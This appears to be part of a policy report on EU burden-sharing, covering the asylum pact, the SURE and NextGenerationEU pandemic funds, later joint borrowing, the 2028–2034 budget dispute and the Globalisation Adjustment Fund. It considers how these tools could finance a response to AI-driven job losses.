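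The pact's defenders reasonably reply that asylum applications fell by about a quarter in 2025, so arrival states need less help. Magnus Brunner, the responsible commissioner, has said that member states consider the present level sufficient. Spain and Cyprus, which depend on the help, are less satisfied. Both abstained in the vote on the first pool, and Spain's interior minister complained that the quota "cannot become a haggling over numbers".

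The pact has also brought in some governments that used to refuse everything. In June, Hungary had no plan to implement it and rejected it in its "current form", according to XpatLoop's *Hungary Rejects EU Migration Pact in 'Current Form'* (2026). Six months later it pledged €9.96 million of support, though Német points out that this need not mean paying any cash. Hungary's change of government may explain the shift more than the pact does, but Slovakia moved the same way without changing its government.

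### Why Ukrainians were different

In 2022, countries that had resisted the EU's asylum quotas took in far more people than the quotas had required. On March 4, eight days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, EU governments unanimously activated a temporary protection law unused since 2001. It let Ukrainians live, work and go to school in the EU without individual asylum procedures, and they could choose which country to live in. By the end of 2023, more than four million people had this status. About 950,000 of them were in Poland, over 150 times the number of asylum seekers it had refused under the quotas. Czechia, which had taken 12 people under the quotas, hosted about 370,000.

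The cost of housing and schooling newcomers therefore cannot explain the refusals of 2015. Poland's quota was about one person for every 6,000 inhabitants. Poles and Czechs saw Ukrainians as neighbors under attack from a country that threatened them too, and most of the first arrivals were women and children. Many voters saw the mainly Muslim asylum seekers of 2015 as culturally foreign, and several governments had won support by promising to keep them out. The procedure probably mattered too, because Ukrainians could already enter without visas and chose where to go, so no government had to tell its voters that Brussels had assigned people to them.

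But temporary protection did not spread the burden evenly. Czechia hosted many times more Ukrainians per inhabitant than France, and much of the EU's financial help was permission to spend existing regional funds on refugees. Ukrainians have also become less welcome. In 2025 Poland made child benefit for Ukrainian parents conditional on having a job.

### People and money

To meet an asylum quota, a government has to offer places, approve individual asylum seekers, house them and defend the decision to the town that receives them. A majority in Brussels can impose the quota, but national officials have to carry it out, and they can stop at any of these steps. Money for another country's unemployed is much less visible. The Commission can borrow €10 billion, divide it in any proportion and repay it over decades, and no town has to host anyone. The money also stays where the Commission sends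 it, whereas an asylum seeker placed in Romania may leave for Germany.

The pact's first year partly supports this. Of the 19 countries that had to contribute in 2026, nine chose to give only money and seven accepted relocations. But the money also fell short, even though the full €600 million would cover only about 0.3% of the yearly cost of the 5-point reference shock. This is partly because governments renegotiate the pool every year, and each can see how little the others are offering. They can't renegotiate their ordinary contributions to the EU budget each year, because a formula determines what they owe.

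Enforcement is also easier with money, at least against some countries. The Commission could deduct Hungary's fine because Hungary receives more from the EU than it pays. The Commission would have much less to withhold from Germany or the Netherlands, whose contributions would matter most in a labor shock.

The comparison with asylum becomes closer if the unemployed move to another member state. Laid-off Italians or Romanians looking for work in Munich would compete with local people for jobs and housing, and a German government could not send them elsewhere under a quota, because as EU citizens they have a treaty right to be there.

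## How the pandemic produced common debt

In July 2020 all 27 EU governments agreed to borrow up to €750 billion together and to distribute more than half of it as grants. Four months earlier, some of them had been blocking mask exports. The EU has never shared an expense on this scale in any other crisis. The pandemic also produced SURE, the closest the EU has come to a common program for protecting jobs.

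### From export bans to a common fund

In late February 2020 Italy asked the other members for masks through the EU's civil protection system, and none offered any at first. In early March France requisitioned masks and Germany banned the export of protective equipment. The Commission persuaded both countries to relax these measures within about two weeks, partly by controlling exports from the EU as a whole, so that supplies sold to a neighbor would not end up outside Europe. By then governments had begun closing borders or bringing back checks, and queues of trucks at the German-Polish border stretched for tens of kilometers.

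The EU's first economic measures mostly let each government spend its own money. On March 19 the Commission relaxed its limits on subsidies to firms, and four days later finance ministers suspended the deficit rules. On March 12 the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, had said the bank was "not here to close spreads", and Italy's borrowing costs jumped. Six days later the ECB announced that it would buy up to €750 billion of bonds, and it eventually raised that limit to €1,850 billion. It could buy more bonds from countries under pressure, and it included Greek bonds, which its earlier bond-buying program had excluded.

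Cheap borrowing still left each government with its own debt. On March 25 the leaders of France, Italy, Spain and six other countries called for a common debt instrument. Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland resisted. The Dutch finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra, had suggested that the Commission investigate why some countries had so little room in their budgets. Portugal's prime minister called the suggestion "repugnant".

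In April finance ministers agreed on loans. Cooper's *European Solidarity in Action* describes a €540 billion package, with €240 billion from the ESM for governments, €200 billion from the European Investment Bank for companies and €100 billion from SURE for workers. Spain hoped that SURE would lead to a permanent European unemployment scheme. The Netherlands was determined to prevent that, and ministers made SURE temporary.

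Germany changed its position in May, when Chancellor Angela Merkel and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed €500 billion in grants funded by common borrowing. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden answered with a plan that offered only loans. The Commission then proposed €500 billion in grants and €250 billion in loans. Leaders reached a deal on July 21, after more than four days of what Chrysoloras and Buttler (2020) call "acrimonious negotiations".

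| Measure | Announced | First money |
|---|---|---|
| ECB pandemic bond purchases | March 18, 2020 | March 26, 2020 |
| SURE | April 2, 2020 | October 2020 |
| NextGenerationEU's main fund | May 27, 2020 | August 2021 |

The ECB could act in eight days because it needed no government's approval, but NextGenerationEU could not start until all 27 countries ratified a higher ceiling on the EU's revenue. National governments therefore paid for the first wave of job support themselves. More than 40 million workers used job-retention schemes between March and September 2020, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Support to mitigate Unemployment Risks in an Emergency (SURE)* (2022), and SURE had made no loans by then.

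### How SURE worked

Suppose a hotel in Seville closed during the lockdown and put 40 employees on furlough. They kept their contracts, and the Spanish state paid most of their lost wages. To cover the cost, Spain borrowed from the Commission, which raised the money by selling bonds and lent it on at the same interest rate.

SURE was based on Article 122, so a qualified majority in the Council could adopt it. In practice every government had a veto, because lending could not start until all 27 had signed guarantees worth €25 billion in total. Each country's guarantee was proportional to its national income, so Germany guaranteed more than €6 billion, although it never borrowed from the scheme.

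The Commission told the auditors that it would probably call on these guarantees first if a borrower missed a payment. If one guarantor then failed to pay on time, the others would have to cover its share. The EU budget would pay whatever remained, using the headroom under its revenue ceiling.

The rules also limited repayments to €10 billion in any one year, and the three largest borrowers together could take no more than 60% of the money. Italy borrowed €27.4 billion, Spain €21.3 billion and Poland €11.2 billion, which used up that 60%. The largest borrowers would reach the same limit sooner in a labor shock that hit a few large countries much harder than the rest.

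Nineteen countries borrowed €98.4 billion through SURE, for an average of 14.5 years. Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden did not, mainly because they could borrow cheaply on their own. The Commission estimates that the borrowers saved €9 billion in interest, including €3.8 billion for Italy. Romania saved the equivalent of 28% of its loan because investors charged it much more than they charged the EU. The interest saved is a better measure of what SURE gave its borrowers than the sum it lent, and it is less than a tenth as large. According to EU Monitor, the borrowers spent €122 billion on eligible measures, so they still bore most of the expense.

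SURE could not have paid for much of what an AI labor shock would require. According to the auditors, it did not cover unemployment benefits or programs that help jobless people find work. The hotel in Seville could reopen and take its staff back, but if an insurer replaces its claims clerks with software, a furlough only postpones their dismissal. Fischer, Strauss and Spasova (2026), in *A European unemployment, reinsurance scheme revisited*, argue for a permanent successor to SURE but accept that job-retention schemes may not suit structural changes such as those caused by new technology.

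### How many jobs the schemes saved

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the European instrument for temporary Support* (2025) reports that the schemes SURE helped fund reached about 31.5 million people, almost a third of workers in the borrowing countries, and more than 2.5 million firms in 2020. It estimates that job-retention schemes in those countries saved 1.03 million to 1.62 million jobs that year.

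The estimate comes from an external study, *Evaluation of the European Instrument for Temporary Support* (2024), and relies on Okun's law, the observation that unemployment tends to rise when output falls:

expected rise in unemployment = *a* + *b* × fall in GDP

The researchers estimated *a* and *b* from pre-pandemic data, then used each country's fall in GDP in 2020 to predict how much its unemployment rate would rise. If the formula predicted a rise of 3 percentage points and the actual rise was 1, they converted the 2-point difference into a number of jobs saved. Italy and Spain account for about two-thirds of the jobs saved.

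This method counts everything that kept unemployment down as an effect of job-retention schemes, including ECB purchases, loan guarantees and the suspension of bankruptcy rules. It is also biased in the other direction, because Italy, Spain and Belgium already had such schemes before 2020. Those schemes held down past unemployment, so the formula predicts too small a rise.

Ounnas (2024), in *The Employment Effects of Job Retention Schemes During the Covid-19 Pandemic*, gives a much larger estimate. He compared groups of workers, such as waiters in hospitality, according to whether and when they began using the schemes. He estimates that the schemes saved about 75 jobs for every 100 workers on them. Applied to 18.5 million workers in the EU outside Germany, that rate gives 13.9 million jobs saved.

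Much of the gap comes from how jobs are counted. A scheme that protects four people for three months each can be counted as protecting four jobs or one full-year job. The Commission's estimate is an annual average and excludes countries that did not borrow from SURE, such as France. Converting SURE's beneficiaries to full-year equivalents and applying a cautious version of Ounnas' ratio gives about 2.8 million jobs. Ounnas' central ratio implies that about 25% of the supported jobs would have survived without help, and he finds no significant effect two or three quarters after workers joined a scheme.

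A comparison with the United States appears to favor the European approach. In 2020 employment fell by 6.2% in the United States and by 1.4% in the EU. The unemployment rate also rose more in the United States, by 4.4 percentage points against 0.4, but part of that difference reflects how workers were classified. In the second quarter, more than 70% of newly unemployed Americans were on temporary layoff, and statisticians would have counted many people in a similar position in Spain as employed.

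These numbers don't isolate the effect of SURE, because governments might have run the same schemes with their own money. Cooper notes that Greece, Hungary, Romania and Slovenia introduced new schemes only after the Commission had announced SURE. In early 2021 a majority of borrowing governments said SURE had influenced their decisions. But when evaluators asked officials again in 2024, most said their countries had introduced the schemes independently of it. Most plausibly, the cheap loans made some schemes more generous or longer.

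The auditors also found weak data. Successive Commission reports put the number of people SURE supported in 2021 at 5 million, 3 million and then 9 million. All but one of the borrowing countries had detected irregularities or suspected fraud in their schemes.

### What the frugal governments got

The frugal governments of 2020 were Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, often joined by Finland. They had opposed both the recovery fund and direct transfers, according to Eurasia Review's *EU Council Brokers Historic Stimulus Pact*. Agence Europe's *EU leaders reach a compromise on €750 billion post-Covid-19 European recovery plan* reports that the summit satisfied them by cutting the grants from €500 billion to €390 billion and raising the loans from €250 billion to €360 billion.

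Austria, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden also received fixed reductions in their budget contributions, worth about €7.6 billion a year in total. Austria's reduction roughly doubled during the summit. Countries may also keep 25% of the customs duties they collect, up from 20%, which benefits the Netherlands because so many goods arrive through Rotterdam. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, wanted a veto over payments to countries that failed to reform, but got only the right to have national leaders discuss a disputed payment before it is made.

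Leaders cut grants for programs that the EU runs in common and spared the money for national governments. The European Council's draft before the summit set aside €310 billion of grants for the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the main fund, which pays governments directly. The final figure was €312.5 billion, according to a summary of the deal from EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber. Meanwhile, the addition to the EU's research program fell from €13.5 billion to €5 billion, and the addition to its investment fund fell from €30.3 billion to €5.6 billion. Each leader could announce a national sum at home without having to defend the joint programs.

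After Hungary and Poland objected, leaders also softened a plan to make EU money depend on the rule of law. The EP Think Tank (2020) describes the final wording as vaguer than earlier proposals. The two governments still held up the package in November until the others agreed to limits on how the Commission would use the new rule.

### Who received the grants

The main fund divided 70% of its grants by a formula that used no data from the pandemic. Each country's share was proportional to:

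population × (EU GDP per person ÷ national GDP per person) × (national unemployment ÷ EU unemployment)

The EU's *Methodology for the calculation of the maximum financial contribution per Member State* (2021) allocated 70% of the money partly by each country's average unemployment rate from 2015 to 2019. The formula capped extreme values, so Spain's rate, which was more than twice the EU average, counted as one and a half times the average. For the other 30%, the fall in GDP in 2020 and 2021 replaced unemployment.

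The table gives the first allocation from *Recovery and Resilience Facility*, in billions of euros at 2018 prices. The last column is a rough calculation of what each country would repay if EU countries split the €312.5 billion in proportion to their 2019 GDP.

| Country | 70% part | 30% part | Total grants | Share of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 44.7 | 20.7 | 65.5 | 40 |
| Spain | 43.5 | 15.7 | 59.2 | 28 |
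| France | 22.7 | 14.7 | 37.4 | 54 |
| Poland | 18.9 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 12 |
| Germany | 15.2 | 7.5 | 22.7 | 77 |
| Greece | 12.6 | 3.6 | 16.2 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 3.7 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 18 |

On this calculation, Italy's net gain was about €25 billion, well under half of the headline figure, and Germany's net cost was about €55 billion. Poorer countries that the pandemic had hurt less also received a good deal of money under the formula. Poland received more per inhabitant than Belgium, although Poland's economy shrank by about 2% in 2020 and Belgium's by about 5%.

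According to Agence Europe's *Revision of envelopes allocated to Member States under Next Generation EU*, the Commission recalculated the 30% part in June 2022, once it knew how far GDP had actually fallen. Spain gained about €7.7 billion and Belgium lost about €1.4 billion. An unemployment fund could adjust its payments the same way, although finance ministers dislike losing money they have already planned to spend.

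The Commission has until 2058 to repay what it borrowed. Leaders agreed that new EU revenues would go towards early repayment. Governments now disagree over whether to repay the debt on schedule or refinance it.

### What the money achieved

A country receives each instalment when it reaches agreed milestones and targets, regardless of how much it spent. One of Spain's milestones was a labor law that restricted temporary contracts. By October 2026 governments had met 4,082 of almost 6,000 milestones and targets, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pandemic recovery facility hits €450 billion milestone* (2026). The Commission had paid out €450 billion and was assessing requests for the remaining €123 billion, with a December 31 deadline for the last payments, according to the European Commission's *Recovery and Resilience Facility Annual Report 2026* (2026).

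Governments took all the grants but only about half the loans. The final total is €360 billion in grants and €213 billion in loans, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's €573b recovery fund nears completion as final requests submitted* (2026). The fund had offered up to €386 billion in loans at current prices. Countries that could borrow as cheaply as the EU had little reason to take the loans. Germany borrowed nothing but received €30.3 billion in grants, The Brussels Times' *Germany secures final €6b in EU recovery funding as 36,000 buildings upgraded* (2026) reports.

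Payment by milestone makes the fund hard to evaluate. The European Court of Auditors' *RRF traceability and transparency* (2026) found that milestones mostly measure outputs, such as a finished building or a new law, rather than results. In four countries that the auditors examined closely, most completed projects had cost less than planned, but the Commission does not collect actual costs for each project. Countries must publish their 100 largest recipients, but public bodies received over 80% of the listed amounts, so the lists rarely show which companies did the work. Dell'Omodarme (2026) reported in *Recovery* that the Commission called the fund "an effective tool with robust safeguards for transparency".

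Other audits are similarly critical. The European Court of Auditors' *Fraud in the EU’s €650 billion COVID fund* (2026) warns that data on suspected fraud is incomplete and that the EU may not get stolen money back. Poland Insight's *EU recovery funds still falling short in supporting European businesses* describes an audit that found that few of the completed reforms for businesses have had a meaningful effect. These findings give the frugal governments arguments against another fund. But the auditors mostly complain that nobody can tell whether the money was wasted, which does not prove that it was.

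The fund was also too slow to rescue jobs. By the end of 2021, EU unemployment had returned to about its pre-pandemic level, and the fund had paid out only a little over €60 billion. National job-retention schemes and ECB purchases had got most governments through the worst months. The fund mainly paid for investment afterwards, although the promise of it may have helped reassure investors in 2020.

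### The German ruling

More than 2,000 Germans, led by the economist Bernd Lucke, challenged the law approving the borrowing. In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court stopped the president from signing it for nearly four weeks, which held up the entire fund.

The court rejected the complaints in December 2022, by six votes to one. It found that the borrowing did not obviously exceed the EU's powers, because it was for a defined purpose, a fixed maximum amount and a limited time, and did not exceed the EU's own resources. The judges doubted whether all the spending, for example on climate projects, had enough to do with the pandemic, but did not consider this an obvious breach.

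A fund of fixed size for people who lose their jobs between, say, 2028 and 2030 could probably meet the same conditions. A permanent power to borrow for unemployment would be much easier to challenge, and opponents in Germany have already shown how to delay common borrowing.

### Why governments agreed

No government had caused the virus, as many accounts of the deal emphasise. This helps explain why the grants came without a troika, since creditors could hardly tell Italy that it had brought the pandemic on itself. But it does not explain why Germany rejected common debt in March and Merkel proposed it in May, because Italy was equally blameless in both months. Hoekstra had also made past budgets an issue despite the pandemic being no government's fault.

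The outlook for the single market did change during those weeks. By May the Commission had approved nearly €2 trillion of national aid to firms, and Germany accounted for about half of it. If German firms survived on subsidies and their Italian competitors closed, Italy would have less reason to keep its market open to them. German manufacturers also relied on customers and suppliers in the countries the pandemic had hit hardest.

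The approved amounts of state aid exaggerate Germany's advantage, because they were upper limits and consisted largely of loan guarantees. By the end of 2020 Germany had granted about €104 billion, compared with €155 billion in France and €108 billion in Italy. Spain had granted about 7% of its GDP and Germany about 3%. Still, German firms knew their government could afford more if they needed it, while companies elsewhere could not count on that. Germany put together a €9 billion rescue for the airline Lufthansa, and an EU court did not annul the Commission's approval of the largest part until 2023. NextGenerationEU did little to correct this imbalance, because its first money arrived more than a year after firms had needed help.

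Germany also had a direct interest in the deal because it sells more than half of its exports within the EU. Spread over 30 years, a net cost of €55 billion is less than €2 billion a year, or about 0.05% of German GDP. The alternative to common borrowing was to rely more on the ECB. That became riskier on May 5, 2020, when Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that an earlier ECB bond-buying program had partly exceeded the bank's powers. Merkel and Macron presented their plan 13 days later.

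These interests explain Germany's change of position better than sympathy does, but they do not explain why four smaller governments did not use their vetoes. The rebates and the loss of Germany as an ally helped persuade them. Their leaders could also promise voters that the borrowing would happen only once. The Netherlands had already insisted on this limit for SURE, and the German court later relied on it.

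An AI labor shock would give Germany some of the same reasons to act, since unemployed Italians buy fewer German cars. But governments would find it harder to promise a single, temporary effort if the lost jobs were not coming back. The emergency would also be less obvious than in March 2020, when people could see without statistics that restaurants and factories had closed. If AI reduced employment over three years, partly because firms hired fewer people, governments might spend much of that time arguing about whether a shock was under way.

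## How the EU borrows when governments disagree

The frugal governments accepted the pandemic fund on the understanding that it would not be repeated. The EU has not borrowed to give its members grants since then, but it has kept borrowing to lend. EU borrowing since 2020 passed €600 billion in 2025, making the EU the fifth-largest public borrower in the euro area, according to *The EU’s 2028-2034 Multiannual Financial Framework and the future of joint borrowing* (Spielberger and Howarth, 2025).

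### The energy crisis of 2022

After Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, wholesale gas prices rose to more than ten times their usual level. By early 2023, EU governments had set aside about €540 billion to protect households and firms, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Germany accounted for about €158 billion of that.

In September 2022 Germany announced a plan worth up to €200 billion, which annoyed governments that could not afford one. Two European commissioners, Paolo Gentiloni and Thierry Breton, called for common loans on the model of SURE. Germany refused, noting that much of the pandemic fund's lending was still unused. In the end, members could apply for the remaining loans of about €225 billion and shared €20 billion in new grants. The EU raised the €20 billion by selling emissions permits, which power stations and factories need to emit carbon dioxide. The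 grants came to less than 4% of what governments had set aside themselves.

The Commission again relaxed its limits on subsidies. By January 2023 it had approved roughly €672 billion of aid, of which Germany accounted for 53%, France for 24% and Italy for about 7%. As in the pandemic, these amounts were maximums, and firms received much less.

In October 2022, EU governments used Article 122, the treaty's emergency article, to require a levy of at least 33% on the unusually high profits of oil, gas and coal companies. Article 122 let them pass the levy by qualified majority, although EU tax measures normally need unanimity. ExxonMobil sued, arguing that the Council had exceeded its powers. Each country kept what it collected, so the levy moved no money from countries with large energy companies to countries without them.

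EU governments mostly paid separately for the energy crisis, although the shock came from outside and hit all of them at once. This suggests that such shocks don't always lead governments to share the cost. They had less reason to share it in this case because Germany's dependence on Russian gas was partly its own choice, the pandemic fund still had money in it, and EU unemployment stayed close to a record low. An AI labor shock would differ at least in its effect on unemployment.

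### What backs an EU bond

The Commission can borrow cheaply because headroom, the gap between the EU's revenue ceiling and its planned spending, backs its bonds. If a country misses a payment on an EU loan, the Commission can call on all members for extra money in proportion to their national income, up to the ceiling. No parliament has to vote again, because each country has already ratified the ceiling.

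Spielberger and Howarth report that the Commission has proposed a ceiling of 1.75% of GNI for 2028–2034 and spending of up to 1.29%. The difference, 0.46% of GNI, would be worth about €90 billion a year at the GNI expected for 2027. A further 0.25% would back only the proposed crisis mechanism, and the 0.6% that governments added to the ceiling in 2020 can back only pandemic debt.

Headroom has to cover the payments due in a single year, not the whole debt. Suppose the Commission lends €100 billion at 3% interest. If the borrowers repay in equal parts over five years, they owe €23 billion in the first year. If they repay over 40 years instead, they owe €5.5 billion in the first year, so the same headroom can back about four times as much lending.

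Until 2021 the Commission gave borrowers the same terms as its own bonds, and under SURE it offered loans of up to 15 years. It now pools the money it raises and can replace short bonds as they mature, so it can lend for 40 years or more.

The guarantee comes from the same governments that borrow, a weakness that would matter in a large labor shock. If Italy could not repay an EU loan, it would probably also struggle to pay its share of the extra money called from members, and the others would have to cover that share too.

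### Defense loans

In May 2025 ministers adopted SAFE, a program of up to €150 billion in loans for buying weapons. They used Article 122 again, and the European Parliament, which had no vote, challenged the legal basis in court that August.

Borrowers have up to 45 years to repay and owe no principal for the first ten. Nineteen countries applied, and their allocations used up the full €150 billion. Poland received the largest, €43.7 billion. Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and Sweden did not apply, but they guarantee the loans through the headroom, as all member states do. Denmark and Finland, both frugal on most budget questions, applied for small amounts.

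The net payers could accept SAFE fairly easily. They lose money only if a borrower defaults, and the rules favor European manufacturers, so German arms companies could expect orders. Russia threatened the guarantors as well as the borrowers.

Even a cheap EU loan counts as public debt for the country that borrows, so governments do not always want one. Italy was still undecided about its €14.9bn defence loan in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU grows impatient over Italy's hesitancy on €14.9bn defence loan* (2026). A government that had lost part of its tax base to AI might hesitate to borrow for unemployment benefits for the same reason.

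### The loan to Ukraine

In December 2025, EU leaders wanted to finance Ukraine from the Russian central bank assets that Europe had frozen. Most of these assets are held at a securities depository in Brussels, and Belgium feared that Russia would hold it liable. The leaders agreed instead to borrow jointly and lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027.

Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia did not want to pay, so the agreement freed them from any financial obligation. The other 24 members went ahead under enhanced cooperation, using the treaty's article on financial help for non-member countries. Ukraine pays no interest and has to repay only if Russia pays it reparations, so the loan is very close to a grant. At 3%, interest would cost the 24 countries about €2.7 billion a year. If Russia never pays and Europe does not use the frozen Russian assets, the 24 countries will also owe the €90 billion,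 and Germany's share would be about €23 billion.

The exemption did not fully remove Hungary's veto. Governments had to amend the seven-year budget regulation before the headroom could guarantee the loan, and all 27 had to agree to the amendment. Hungary refused in February 2026 because of a dispute over Russian oil piped to it through Ukraine. In March the French president, Emmanuel Macron, insisted that leaders had agreed unanimously and that there was "no Plan B", as European Pravda's *Macron on €90bn for Ukraine* (2026) reported. The loan passed only in April, shortly before a summit in Cyprus, according to Papunen and Zamponi (2026), in *Outcome of the meetings of EU leaders, 23-24 April 2026*. Viktor Orbán had lost the Hungarian election less than two weeks earlier.

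| | Energy response, 2022 | SAFE, 2025 | Ukraine loan, agreed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EU money | €20bn in grants, plus leftover pandemic loans | Up to €150bn in loans | €90bn loan |
| Legal basis | Ordinary EU law for the grants | Article 122 | Article 212, through enhanced cooperation |
| Guarantee | None needed for the grants; headroom for the loans | Headroom | Headroom, without cost to three states |
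| Participants | All 27 | 19 borrow, all 27 guarantee | 24 pay, Ukraine receives |
| Who bears the loss | Members gave up permit revenue | The borrower, or all 27 if it defaults | The 24, unless Russia pays |

### What limits further borrowing

SAFE and the existing loans to Ukraine already take up part of the general headroom. The Commission wants it to cover another €100 billion for Ukraine as well, and probably Catalyst Europe, a new fund that would lend governments up to €150 billion for investment. If leaders cut planned spending by a tenth but kept the ceiling at 1.75%, the headroom would grow by about 0.13% of GNI, or €26 billion a year, but the governments that want the cut would probably ask for a lower ceiling too.

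EU law limits how the bloc can borrow when governments disagree. Article 122 suits temporary emergencies, and enhanced cooperation, in which some member states act without the rest, needs a group willing to pay. Euronews reported in February 2026 that António Costa, the president of the European Council, named enhanced cooperation as one way around deadlock, while Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said she preferred to act with all 27 countries.

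Another problem with grants is that the EU itself has to find the money to repay the bonds. Repaying the pandemic grants will cost about €24 billion a year from 2028, according to an article for the EESC, an EU advisory body. That figure doesn't include any new borrowing for unemployed workers, and the repayments are already one of the main disputes in the budget talks.

### The 2028–2034 budget

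The Commission's July 2025 proposal for the next seven-year budget was almost €2 trillion at current prices, compared with about €1.2 trillion for the present one. It included new loans but no debt-funded grants. Spielberger and Howarth conclude that future common borrowing will probably fund only cheap loans, since the Commission itself now describes the pandemic grants as a one-off.

The figures in the table come from Wahl (2026), in *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget*, and from EUalive's *Italy set to reject Costa’s budget*.

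| Date | Who proposed it | Size at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | European Commission | €1.76 trillion |
| April 2026 | European Parliament | €1.78 trillion, with debt repayment on top |
| June 2026 | Cyprus, then chairing the Council | €1.73 trillion |
| October 2026 | Ireland, the next chair | about €1.62 trillion |
| November 2026 | António Costa | €1.58 trillion |

Even the last of these was too large for Germany. In August its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, met the leaders of Austria, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden, and the six called for cuts of "several hundred billion euros", according to the German Federal Government's *A sense of proportion, realism and a willingness to reform* (2026). Merz wanted to cut €400 billion, and without cuts Germany's contribution could rise to well over €50 billion a year, according to Il Foglio's *The EU’s path to resolving the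 budget equation* (2026). Costa's version cut €204 billion at current prices. EUalive's *EU budget* reports that Merz replied that €200 billion was the least anyone could call several hundred billion.

Seventeen countries on the other side, led by Italy and Romania, want to protect farm payments and regional funds. Costa cut those items by only 5.1% from the Commission's proposal. He cut funding for competitiveness, innovation and security by 16.2%, although Merz had named competitiveness as the main priority. Leaders had made a similar choice in the pandemic deal of July 2020.

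The summit of November 26–27, 2026 was scheduled for two days but ended early on the second, after more than 12 hours of talks. Denmark, Sweden, Belgium and Austria boycotted some of Costa's small-group meetings because they objected to the format, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Macron called the proposed cuts a "strategic mistake".

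Leaders will try again on December 17–18. The positions had not visibly moved by December 4, when Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni was still asking von der Leyen for a more balanced budget, according to Euronews' *Meloni to von der Leyen* (2026). Macron has said he could not conclude a deal after December 31 because of France's presidential election, while Meloni and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten say no deadline binds them. If there is still no agreement when the current budget expires at the end of 2027, the treaty extends that year's spending limits. The EU would keep running, but without the new loan programs.

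### The quarrel over the old debt

Some governments want to make room in the budget by repaying the pandemic debt later. According to UNN's *Macron Urges EU Not to Rush Repayment of "COVID" Debt*, Macron called repaying it now "nonsense" in April 2026 and wanted to replace the old bonds with new ones, and the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, supported a delay. Agence Europe's *MFF 2028-2034* reports that in May, 16 southern and eastern countries, including Italy, Spain and Poland, suggested postponing part of the repayment. The Commission expects the debt to cost €168 billion over the seven years from 2028 to 2034.

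A modest delay in repaying the NGEU debt would free little money. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Comparison of annual NGEU debt repayment cost* (2025) compares two schedules that both end in 2058. With equal instalments, the EU would repay €13.9 billion of principal every year. If the instalments grew with the economy, they would start at €8.7 billion and reach €20.9 billion. The second schedule would postpone roughly €31 billion of principal until after 2034. Repaying no principal before 2035 would free about €97 billion, less than half of Costa's cut, and the EU would then have to repay about €18 billion a year until 2058.

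EU officials said in 2024 that the Commission could replace some of the maturing pandemic bonds with new ones as long as it repaid everything by 2058, according to Thomas's *EU Commission To Decide On Rolling Over Some NGEU Debt*. But Germany's representative told ministers in May that postponing repayment could run into constitutional obstacles. Germany and the Netherlands also see it as going back on the 2020 deal. Their objection has some force, since the German court accepted the pandemic borrowing partly because it was limited in time. If governments now extend the repayment schedule, the next promise that a common debt is temporary will be harder to believe.

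The failure in November is weak evidence about what governments would do with millions of people newly out of work. CEPS's *Six months of MFF negotiations* (2026) points out that budget talks rarely produce major change except in response to a crisis or around a strongly shared goal. In February 2020 a summit on the previous seven-year budget collapsed over differences of less than 0.1% of GNI, but five months later the same leaders agreed to borrow €750 billion. The November failure is better evidence that governments would start by refusing, and that this time they would already have the debt from the last crisis to repay.

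### If the objectors were the main guarantors

Since the pandemic, EU governments have agreed to loans more readily than to grants, and those opposed to joint borrowing have sometimes accepted an exemption instead of vetoing it. But the three countries that stayed out of the Ukraine loan have less than 4% of the EU's national income, so their absence raises what each of the other 24 pays by only about 4%.

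The six governments that met in August provide 40% of the EU budget, according to Merz. If they stayed out of a common fund for unemployed workers, each remaining country would pay about two-thirds more. France, Italy and Spain would become the largest guarantors, and investors would demand a higher interest rate than the EU pays today. The fund would then save its borrowers much less money, which would remove most of the reason for borrowing together.

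The objectors might not be able to stop loans, however. The six countries have about 30% of the EU's population, and a blocking minority needs more than 35%. If the other 21 governments agreed, they could adopt an emergency loan program under Article 122 within the existing headroom, and Germany would then guarantee the loans despite having voted against them.

Governments would probably avoid outvoting Germany. When a majority imposed asylum quotas in 2015, some of the outvoted governments refused to comply, and those countries were much less important to the EU's finances than Germany is. Opponents in Germany would also go back to the Constitutional Court.

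Germany might not object to loans. It accepted SAFE and joined the Ukraine loan, though it may never get that money back. But on April 24, 2026, a day after the Ukraine loan received final approval, Merz called any additional EU debt "inconceivable", according to Agence Europe's *EU leaders kick off major budget manoeuvres in Nicosia*. Merz has accepted common borrowing for Ukraine's defense while rejecting it as a way to pay for the EU's ordinary spending. An AI labor shock would fall between the two. Germany could treat loans for the first years as an emergency measure, but grants would need its consent, and so would a higher ceiling once the existing headroom ran out.

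## How far existing EU tools could be scaled up

The EU has two funds that pay grants to help people find new work. It could also lend to governments again, as it did during the pandemic through SURE, which financed job-retention schemes. The Commission has proposed a crisis mechanism that could lend up to about €400 billion. But the grants are small compared with the cost of a large AI labor shock, and each government would have to repay what it borrowed.

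### The Globalisation Adjustment Fund

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (EGF) helps people after large layoffs. A government can apply when at least 200 workers lose their jobs within four months at one company and its suppliers, or within six months in one industry and region. The cause of the layoffs does not matter, so those caused by AI would qualify. The fund gives grants covering 60–85% of the cost of training, careers advice or help with starting a business. It can pay an allowance to people in training, but not ordinary unemployment benefit.

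When the Belgian bus maker Van Hool went bankrupt in April 2024, the EU granted about €8 million to help around 2,400 former workers, or roughly €3,300 each. Belgium had to apply and the Commission had to assess the application before the European Parliament and the Council could release the money, which they did the following year. A government can start helping people earlier and claim the cost afterwards, so the delay affects its budget more than it affects the workers.

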